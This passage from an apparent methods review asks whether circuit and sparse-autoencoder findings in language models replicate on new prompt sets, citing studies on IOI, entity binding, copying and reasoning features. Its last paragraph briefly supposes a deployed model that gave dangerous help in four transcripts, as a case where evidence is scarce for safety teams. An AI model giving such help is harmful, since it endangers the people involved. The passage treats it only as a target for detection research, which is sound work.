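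| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most of the pairs in the totals, 101 of 136, come from entity binding. In all three models, circuits failed to transfer between prompts with names and prompts with letter labels, in both directions. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on those prompts. On prompts with names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73.

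Two-way failures, where each variant's circuit works on its own prompts but not on the other's, are the best evidence that a model handles the two variants differently. One-way failures are harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct but overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93. The last box's circuit also worked well on questions about the first.

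Transfer between the two name orders in GPT-2 small also works well in only one direction. The ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, far below the BABA circuit's 0.85, but the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, almost as high as the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The two clusters that Franco and colleagues found therefore don't correspond to circuits that are useless on each other's prompts. The BABA circuit probably contains most of what the top 5% of edges can recover for ABBA.

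### The noise floor

Faithfulness measured on 200 prompts is only an estimate, so some shortfall is likely even if the mechanism hasn't changed. To measure this noise, Rai and colleagues took two bootstrap samples of a variant's test prompts, computed the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and recorded the absolute difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

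The median floor was 5.6 points, where one point is 0.01 of faithfulness. A circuit that scores 0.86 where the variant's own circuit scores 0.90 would usually pass. Floors ranged from 1.3 points for one addition variant to 21.9 for one entity-binding variant, so no single cut-off would have suited every task. Of the 272 transfers, 100 failed, compared with the roughly 7 expected if resampling noise were the only source of shortfalls.

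One variant, which named boxes by colour, had a noise floor of about 122 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the full one on this variant, so the faithfulness calculation divided by nearly zero. Rai and colleagues excluded the only pair that involved it. That pair's scores ran as high as 2.49 and could have been mistaken for a finding without a noise floor.

The floor keeps the circuit fixed and resamples only the test prompts, so it leaves out variation from the circuit search. Another 600 discovery prompts of the same variant would have produced a somewhat different circuit, which might also have fallen short of the first. The missing control is to find a second circuit on fresh prompts of variant j and measure its shortfall on Dⱼ. A circuit from another variant should count as a failure only if it does clearly worse than this second circuit.

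A shortfall can also exceed the floor without being important. Where floors were lowest, two of the five pairs counted as one-way failures although no shortfall was larger than about 3 points. Few researchers would see a different mechanism even in one of the seven two-way failures, where a circuit scored 0.92 and the variant's own circuit scored 0.98, a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

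Passing also has limited meaning, because the test compares a circuit with the variant's own circuit, which may be poor. GPT-2 small answered only 61% of three-person IOI prompts correctly, and the circuit found on those prompts had a faithfulness of 0.56. The BABA circuit scored 0.68 on them, so it passed easily but left much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

### Averages that hide failures

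A circuit can also pass on two kinds of prompt because it contains a separate mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks in one discovery set. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least matching the score of the single-task circuit on each task. Of the mixed-task circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither.

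This doesn't happen with every mixture. With plain edge attribution patching on the same two tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. But when it does happen, you can't tell from the faithfulness scores. A researcher who puts every kind of prompt into both the discovery set and the test set can get an excellent replication and wrongly conclude that one mechanism handles them all. Splitting by template doesn't prevent this if both sets contain every kind of prompt.

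An average score can hide a failure on one prompt template. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2 small using ABBA and BABA prompts together scored 0.73 on a pooled test set. It scored 0.76 on BABA prompts alone but only 0.40 on ABBA prompts alone.

The problem also affects individual prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's, comparing next-token probabilities rather than just those of two names. The IOI and docstring circuits behaved very differently from the full model on some ordinary prompts from the original tasks. An average can hide this. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 on 180 prompts and 0 on the other 20 still averages 0.90.

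Researchers who claim that a circuit operates on every such prompt, not just on average, should therefore report results for each kind of prompt and examine the worst cases. If the worst prompts share a feature, the claim may not hold for prompts with that feature. Researchers should test this hypothesis on new prompts, because any list of the 20 worst will have something in common.

### What is supposed to stay the same

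A head may keep its function on new prompts while its inputs change, so a claim of generality has to specify which aspect generalises. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, offers a vocabulary for this. He is concerned with whether a finding in one model carries over to another, and he proposes five ways in which the two could correspond, which he calls axes:

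- functional: components in both models do the same thing
- developmental: they appear at the same stage of training
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy the same region of the space of weights

He illustrates two of the axes with heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. For a text of n tokens, let A(i, i−1) be the share of a head's attention that goes from token i to the token before it. The head's score is the average of that share:

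R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i−1), summed from i = 2 to n.

Trott computed this for every head in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. He used sentences from ten English stories and repeated the measurement at 16 points in training. Heads with high scores emerged at nearly the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, for instance, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. The finding that such heads form early therefore generalised across seeds, but a claim about which layer contains them would not have.

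The experiment compares models and varies the text very little, though Trott reports that the heads behaved much the same in all ten stories. He measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't establish that they serve the same function in each model.

Two of the axes, function and relations to other components, are also useful for comparing prompt sets within one model. Both can differ between prompts, while a head's position, training history and configuration stay the same because the weights don't change. On ABBA and BABA prompts, the name mover head in GPT-2 small keeps its function of copying the right name, but its relations change because it receives different signals. A claim about only the head's function therefore replicates across name orders, but a claim about the whole path from input to output does not.

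### Real mechanisms with a limited scope

Some real mechanisms work only on certain prompts, so requiring every finding to replicate on every kind of text would reject true findings. For example, if GPT-2 small marks the right name as the second item of a pair, an account of that signal can be entirely correct for BABA prompts and false for ABBA ones. Rai and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a single circuit for each task. They would define a circuit's scope as the set of prompts that the model processes in the same way, which may not match a task label such as "indirect object identification".

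Findings about a narrow population still need replication. A claim about BABA prompts can be tested on BABA prompts with new wordings, names and places, and it may fail. Results from outside the stated population should not count against the claim. The researcher who reported "the circuit for indirect objects" in general cannot dismiss a failure on ABBA sentences this way, because that claim covers them.

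When a circuit fails on a new kind of prompt, researchers can help explain why by testing it on fresh prompts of the original kind and by searching for a new circuit on the new kind.

| Circuit on fresh prompts of the original kind | Circuit on the new kind | New circuit found on the new kind | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works or fails | The finding was false, or depended on the discovery prompts |
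| Works | Fails | Works | The model handles the new kind at least partly differently |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Undecided: the model may do the task badly, or the method may not suit these prompts |

GPT-2 small gets none of the addition problems in the last row right, so a circuit for addition would fail there because the model has no correct behavior to explain. That failure would not be evidence about the circuit's scope.

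### Telling a narrower claim from an excuse

A researcher can turn any failed replication into a success by excluding the prompts on which it failed. Suppose a feature has no effect, and a researcher measures it on eight prompt sets, then restricts the claim to the four with the highest estimates. By chance alone, the average of those four will be about 1.45 standard errors above zero, and it will pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level about 40% of the time. The researcher may do this honestly, because four prompt sets nearly always share some property that sounds like a reasonable limit on the claim.

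The boundary needs a rule for sorting new prompts before anyone runs the circuit on them, such as "sentences in which the indirect object is the second name". "Sentences that the model processes with this mechanism" would work only if those sentences could be recognised by something other than the circuit's success. Rai and colleagues tried to draw boundaries automatically by grouping prompts for which similar edges had high attribution scores. For the seven two-way failures, the groups largely separated the two variants, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. How to assign a new prompt to a group is still an open question, so a claim about one group's prompts can't yet be tested on new ones.

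If a claim fails on a new kind of text and is narrowed to fit the result, the narrower claim needs to be tested on new data, because the failed test helped to set its boundary. It should predict both where the feature will be active and where it will be inactive. Suppose a feature for legal language is active on statutes but inactive on courtroom dialogue. A researcher might propose that the feature responds to numbered provisions, which predicts that it will be active on the rules of a chess club and inactive on a statute rewritten as continuous prose. If both predictions hold, "numbered provisions" is a better description of the feature than "legal language". Replying only that dialogue isn't really legal language would protect the original claim without making a new prediction.

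Evidence from inside the model can support a boundary on where a finding holds before anyone runs the new test. The split between ABBA and BABA prompts is credible because the name mover head receives different signals in the two cases. Franco and colleagues could observe this without measuring whether either circuit fails on the other's prompts. A boundary supported only by a failed test is more suspect, particularly if the same researcher has already proposed one or two others.

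A narrower scope should also change how the researcher states the result. If a circuit works on three of eight positions in a list, the paper's title shouldn't describe it as an account of how language models keep track of objects. Researchers would be much less tempted to make excuses if they listed, before the test, the kinds of prompt the claim covers and the shortfall on each that would count as a failure. They could still explore other kinds of text, where a failure would help show the mechanism's scope but wouldn't count against the claim.

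## Whether the circuit's parts or its function must replicate

A circuit search on new prompts can return different edges even if the model handles both sets of prompts the same way. This happens when the model has more than one route to the answer, because the search may keep any of them.

### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a model completes "John gave a drink to" by copying "Mary" along two paths, one through head A and one through head B. Ablating either head alone changes almost nothing, because the other still copies the name, but ablating both makes the model fail.

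A researcher searches for the circuit by repeatedly removing the path that seems to matter least, as long as the model still gets the answer right. On the first prompt set, path A matters slightly less than path B, so the search drops A and keeps B. On the second set, B matters slightly less, so the search keeps A. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, yet each gives the right name on both prompt sets. Each is enough for the task, but neither is the only circuit that is. More prompts would make the search more consistent, since one path probably does matter slightly less on average, but that wouldn't make the circuit unique.

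In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the simplest form of non-identifiability in GPT-2 small, where two different circuits perform the same task. After finding one circuit for IOI, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with all the other edges set to zero.

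Removing either of these circuits from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place, so they aren't simply spare copies of each other. Both probably depend on some of the 96 edges they share.

Chen and colleagues also tested three edges that form a chain from the input to the output of GPT-2 small. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed edges one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered. Simple redundancy doesn't fully explain this result, because removing one edge should already break the chain.

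### Many explanations of one small network

GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to check them all. Before their work on bootstrap samples, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every one (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

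A network can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately. Méloux and colleagues tried to interpret each of 85 XOR circuits by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when they intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

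As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary edge count as different. The number fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four. A language model has to do far more than that with its weights, so the counts from toy networks may not apply to it.

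Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not need a unique explanation. For that purpose, a replication could test what a circuit does and ignore which edges it contains.

### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this kind of test to a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer to very common in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands. The researchers drew three prompt sets per condition and searched for a circuit on each set using automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which patches edges one at a time and drops those that barely change the output. Repeating this in five Pythia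 models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits' edges seemed to depend on word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But the Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032, and in the largest model even circuits from the same band averaged just 0.385, so most of the disagreement was not due to frequency.

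To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If the extra edges were specialized for rare words, they should have helped mainly on rare words. In Pythia-410M, the extra edges raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on the band they came from and 43.4 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band, while the same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

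In the four models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges common to all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. As in stability selection, a strict cut-off can drop edges that substitute for each other.

Whole circuits didn't always transfer so well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two bands of more common words scored 72% on the two rarer bands, compared with about 83% for circuits found on the rarer bands themselves. Circuits found on the rarer bands showed no such loss on the more common ones. *Many Circuits* attributes this asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Even so, "interchangeable" is too strong a word for the circuits in this model.

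Transfer tests should keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Testing the edges common to all five conditions this way raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points, enough to make a very incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

### Swapping activations between bands

The researchers also used interchange interventions, which don't depend on a circuit search. They ran the full model on a prompt from one band and replaced one layer's activations at the last token with those from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the four larger models then produced the answer to the second prompt at least 94% of the time. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 points.

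The activation swap is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it seems. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the best layer was the last one, where the activations largely contain the answer. Swapping them would therefore transfer the answer even if the model had found it in different ways for rare and common words. The swap shows that the model stores the answer in a common format across frequency bands, but not that it computes the answer in the same way.

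### Whether the tests could have found a difference

As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules and, according to separate ablations, used attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for recall. In these six, circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

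The procedure can therefore detect two very different mechanisms, but smaller differences are harder to detect. The transfer test had 80% power only if a circuit's advantage on its own band was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. These thresholds are approximate because the 15 comparisons for each model come from only three draws of prompts.

The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was significant in all five models. *Many Circuits* treats it as a side effect of patching, because it was absent when the researchers set activations to zero and not significant when they used average activations. Neither result is convincing. Zero ablation damaged the three largest models so badly that the extra edges added at most 0.4 points on any band, too little to compare. With average activations, the estimated advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, which is larger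 than the original estimate but noisier. Some specialisation may therefore be real, but it would be small next to the 45 to 76 points that the extra edges add on their own band in these models.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that circuits found in different ways differ in both their function and their edges. It starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how those systems work. If a provider files an explanation based on a circuit, another competent analyst with the same model and software should arrive at a compatible one.

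The study tests this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the performance metric, the rule for circuit size, the prompt variant, and the random seed used to pick the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and the analysis plan was public before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

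The main result is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements. If N analyses produce a circuit and n_c of them give statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If three analyses give A, A and B, two of the three pairs differ, so F is 2/3. In the study F was 73.2%, and with nine possible statements it could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common statement, given in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and was distributed. The second most common, given in 28.5%, was that it was in the late layers and was sparse.

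New prompts accounted for almost none of this instability. Fixing the seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.0009 and fixing the prompt variant lowered it by 0.008, whereas fixing the metric lowered it by 0.138. New prompts may still change the statement sometimes, because all the other choices were varying when these effects were measured. But a researcher who replicates a circuit on fresh prompts with the same settings would miss most of the instability. Li and Subramani give a similar warning about attribution methods, since the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks (0.56).

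### How circuit size distorts the comparison

The median pair of circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* had a Jaccard index of 4%. This isn't strong evidence that the circuits have little in common, because the index depends heavily on their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their index is 0.1%. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs couldn't have exceeded 4% even if the smaller circuit had always been part of the larger one.

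Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. The study drew random circuits with the same mix of sizes as the real ones, and their flip rate was 67.7%, compared with 73.2% for the real circuits. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component and so always agree, which lowers the random flip rate. The difference is therefore not evidence that the search gives less stable explanations than picking edges at random.

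When the study compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed: the flip rate was 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The reversal comes from the small circuits. At 10 edges, the rates were 45% for real circuits and 73% for random ones, but at 1,000 edges they were 51% and 0%.

The 27.5% figure also makes the real circuits look more stable than they are, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all gave the same statement. Among equal-sized circuits with up to 2,000 edges, about 45% of pairs disagreed. The search finds something real, but the resulting statement depends heavily on the settings.

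### What kappa can and can't settle

Different statements would matter less if the circuits behaved alike. To check this, *Explanation Multiplicity* recorded which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong, on 60% of prompts on average. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average here was 0.015, from which the study concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

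Kappa is a poor measure of agreement between circuits when their accuracy is very high or close to chance, and average accuracy in the study ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts, so that chance agreement is 90.5%. If their five errors fall on different prompts, they agree on 90 prompts and kappa is −0.05. If they share one error, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. A single shared error can therefore move kappa from below chance agreement to above it, even though both circuits do the task nearly perfectly.

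At the other extreme, a circuit that picks the right name 51% of the time hardly does the task. Two such circuits may fail on different prompts because each lacks most of the parts the model uses. A kappa near zero would then not be evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, so these extremes may not explain the whole result. A more basic requirement is to score both circuits on the same prompts. The seed picks the prompts, so unless they were matched first, a comparison across seeds would give a kappa near zero whatever the circuits did.

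The strongest reason to doubt that low kappa means different mechanisms comes from *Many Circuits*, which reports the same measure. In the four larger models, its circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If low kappa did mean different mechanisms, circuits found on similar words would have less in common than circuits found on different words, which is hard to believe.

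The two studies can both be largely right because they vary different things. *Many Circuits* changes the words and keeps the search method and its settings fixed for each model, and nearly all its circuits recover at least 80% of the model's accuracy. *Explanation Multiplicity* mainly changes the analysis and includes many circuits that work badly. A fairer test would select circuits of similar size from different analyses that all perform the task well, and run them on the same new prompts. If they still failed to transfer or responded differently to the same interventions, differences in their edges would be much better evidence of different mechanisms.

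### Edges, behaviour or the verbal claim

What has to replicate depends on what the researcher claims.

| Claim | What should recur on new prompts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour runs through these particular edges | The edges, when the researcher repeats the search | Redundant paths, and a chance level that depends on circuit size |
| This circuit is enough for the task, or the model fails without it | The effect of keeping or removing the original circuit | A test that also keeps unselected edges, or an average that hides failures |
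| The model does the task in a certain way, or in certain layers | The statement, when a fixed rule derives it from the new result | A statement so vague that nearly any circuit would support it |

Edges need to match across prompt sets only for claims about location. Finding a faithful circuit without a given edge seriously undermines the claim that the edge is indispensable, but not the claim that a circuit containing it is enough for the task.

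A claim about parts also has to specify the unit, because the same model can seem to reuse nearly all of its circuit or almost none of it, depending on the unit. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and selected the parts that occurred in at least half of them. These parts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. Ablating the few recurring neurons still did considerable damage on most tasks, so low overlap doesn't mean that the shared part is unimportant.

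The simplest way to check whether a circuit's behaviour replicates is to run two tests on new prompts without changing the circuit. The first test keeps only the circuit, and the second removes it from the full model. The results can differ. In the example with heads A and B, each path passes the first test and fails the second.

Most readers remember the verbal claims about a circuit, and these can hold even when many of its edges change. In Pythia-1.4B, only about 27% of the edges in a typical copying circuit appeared in all five conditions, but all 25 heads that attended from the repeated words to the word to be copied were in the core shared by all five. "The model finds the earlier occurrence and copies the next word" is therefore a much more stable finding than the list of edges. "The behaviour happens in the early layers" was not stable in *Explanation Multiplicity*, though it is a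 vaguer claim.

### The filability rule

*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a rule for deciding when a verbal claim is stable enough to include in a regulatory filing. The provider lists every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and calculates π*, the share that give the commonest statement. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if

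π* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 0.2, at least 80% of the analyses have to agree. The IOI result reached only 41.1%, and even the vaguest version, which had two possible statements, reached only 72.9%. These numbers come from one model and one task, and a planned repeat on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so random circuits of 1,000 edges would pass with a perfect score. A provider could also make the test easier by listing fewer settings or choosing vaguer statements. The score also depends on whether failed analyses are counted. The most common statement came from 3,107 analyses, which is 41.1% of those that produced a circuit but only 19.6% of those that ran. The rule would be more useful if providers also had to report how often random circuits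 of the same size give that statement, and how well the real circuits work on new prompts.

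## Whether replication across prompt sets should be required

Interpretability researchers have no agreed rule about what evidence a finding needs before others accept it. One possible rule is that a researcher who reports that a feature or circuit recurs must show the result on prompts that were not used to find it.

### The case for a requirement

Repeating an interpretability experiment on new prompt sets takes little time and effort. A neuroscientist who wants to repeat a brain scan has to recruit more people, but an interpretability researcher already has the model, and a program can fill templates with new words as fast as the model can process them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* looks for SAE features that accompany GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI. Repeating that search on five generated prompt sets took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

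A second prompt set also helps because readers can't see how many features, layers and thresholds the researcher tried on the first. Corrections for multiple tests depend on that number, and even honest researchers lose count. On fresh prompts, the correction depends only on the number of features tested there.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* accidentally shows how testing on separate articles can expose labels that depend on a single article. The study divided Wikipedia articles into three blocks, with no article in more than one block, and labelled each SAE feature with the token that was most over-represented right after the feature was active. Of the 600 features it selected, at least 118 had the label "send", the second half of "Townsend". That token occurred 140 times in the block used for labelling, always in the same article, and never in the block reserved for the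 final test. If the study had shuffled passages from all the articles before splitting them, "Townsend" would have appeared in every block and the labels would have seemed valid.

Replicating a finding on a separate prompt set takes little work and is informative, so readers can reasonably wonder why a paper leaves it out. Whether they should refuse to believe the paper depends on how much a successful replication establishes and whether some findings don't need one.

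### Strong labels that ablation doesn't support

*Null Controls* also measured how often a well-supported label survives an intervention. It trained four SAEs, on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. A feature passed the descriptive test if its label token appeared more than four times as often after the feature was active as in the text overall. The test rejected all 16 null features used to check it, four per SAE: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a real feature with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active.

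The study then tested the 150 features with the strongest labels from each SAE on the third block of text. It subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The ablation supported a label if it hurt predictions of the label token significantly more than predictions of other tokens. Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

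The labels therefore carry information about what the features do, but the ablation did not support more than half of them. Rejecting all 16 nulls did not reveal this. The nulls were also easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the strongest real features scored well over 100.

The ablation test misses some real effects, so the 45% isn't the share of labels that are right. The study checked this by ablating directions chosen for their influence on the label token. In the two Pythia-160M SAEs, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labels. In the Pythia-410M SAEs, ablating the chosen directions often hurt other tokens more than the label token, so these directions couldn't serve as a check. Activating each feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, but this test had no matched controls. About 30% of the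 features passed neither test.

*Null Controls* didn't remeasure the labels on a second block, so nobody knows how many of the unsupported ones would have replicated as correlations. Many probably would have, because a label can correctly describe when a feature is active even if the model makes little use of the feature. In those cases, a second prompt set would confirm the correlation without showing that the model relies on the feature.

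### Surface words shared by both prompt sets

A replication can also succeed because both prompt sets have the same flaw. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to respond to reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. Ma and colleagues did this with two collections of reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields, and kept the top 100 features for each collection in each model layer they studied.

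Using one collection for discovery and the other for testing would not rule out a feature that responds to words like "wait", "but" and "let". The collections cover different subjects, but step-by-step solutions on any subject contain such words, so the feature would pass on both.

To find out how common this was, Ma and colleagues took the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. In their main experiments, between 45 and 90 of the top 100 features became more active with the mathematics collection, and between 56 and 83 with the general one. These counts use a lenient cut-off. They include any feature whose activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways to insert the words. With a cut-off of 0.8, the counts ranged from 23 to 66.

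Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that the inserted words had not activated. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, guess what each feature responded to and write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature and reworded reasoning that barely activated it. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This test is severe because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature with a few exceptions could fail, so the inserted words are more convincing evidence. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

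They give a mathematical reason to expect this problem from SAEs in particular. Suppose the model's activation during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. A common way to train an SAE adds a penalty of λ for each unit of feature activity. In the simplest case, this penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. Let a and b both be 1, λ be 0.4, and the number of other directions be 100. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coefficients are typically only about 0.1 in size, so the penalty wipes out roughly 95% of them, and about 1% of that part's total squared size survives. The cue and the rest started out equally large, but the SAE keeps little except the cue. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma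 and colleagues offer the calculation only as motivation for their experiments.

### The "keys" feature

A feature can predict a model's behaviour without causing it. In *Reading Task Failure*, GPT-2 small answered 300 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and got 61 wrong. The feature most strongly associated with these errors, number 17,491 of 24,576, had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. Its average activation was 10.28 on the wrong answers and 0.18 on the right ones.

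In each prompt, someone handed over one of eight things, such as a drink, a book or "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. The study tested whether "the keys" activated a cryptography feature that disrupted the search for the right name. Removing the feature from the 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, so that feature alone did not cause the failures. Several features together, or something in an earlier layer, could still be responsible. GPT-2 may not have confused the names at all, because the scoring counted any first word other than the right name as an error, including "the".

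The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% across five generated prompt sets, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of them. *Reading Task Failure* treats this as a sign that the feature is not robust. The evidence for that is weak, because the features that replaced it had effect sizes between 2.78 and 2.90 in the original ranking, close to its own 2.93. If replication required the same feature to rank first, this finding would fail because of a near-tie. It would probably pass a weaker requirement that the feature still predict errors, since every prompt with "the keys" would activate it again. Neither requirement would have tested whether the feature caused the errors, which a single ablation did.

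### Claims about one case

Some findings don't need a second prompt set. To refute the claim that a feature responds only to reasoning, Ma and colleagues needed just one text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature. More prompts can't undo a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the same text. The same goes for the claim that a model can do something at least once.

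Supporters of a replication requirement can accept a single example as evidence that something can happen, because that claim doesn't imply that it happens regularly. But readers may mistake the example for a typical case. A researcher who searched 10,000 prompts to find one good case should report that, because "this can happen" leaves a very different impression from "this happens about once in 10,000 prompts."

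An account of a single prompt is also exempt. Franco and colleagues, for example, traced a separate circuit for each IOI sentence. Explaining why the model answered "Mary" on one of these sentences requires interventions on that sentence. Its behaviour on other sentences can't settle the question, because the model may process them differently.

Selection can still bias the results, because a researcher can try thousands of interventions and report the ones that fit the explanation. The counterpart of a second prompt set is a second set of interventions, which the researcher holds back while developing the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that head A copies the name and head B only marks its position. Before patching each head with its activity from a sentence about Anna and Tom, the researcher can write down what the explanation predicts will happen.

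### Rare behaviours

Replication is hardest to justify requiring when natural prompts are scarce. In *Null Controls*, 191 of the 600 selected features had labels too rare in the third block to test, and 141 of those labels didn't occur there at all. Counting the untested features as failures would have lowered the share that ablation supported from 45% to 31%. A strict requirement would make the same mistake of counting features that couldn't be tested as failures.

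A safety team might have four transcripts in which a deployed model gave dangerous help, and find a feature that is more active in each than in a matched transcript where the model refused. With four pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, and splitting the pairs evenly between discovery and testing would leave almost no data for the test. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, collecting 30 cases means searching about three million conversations.

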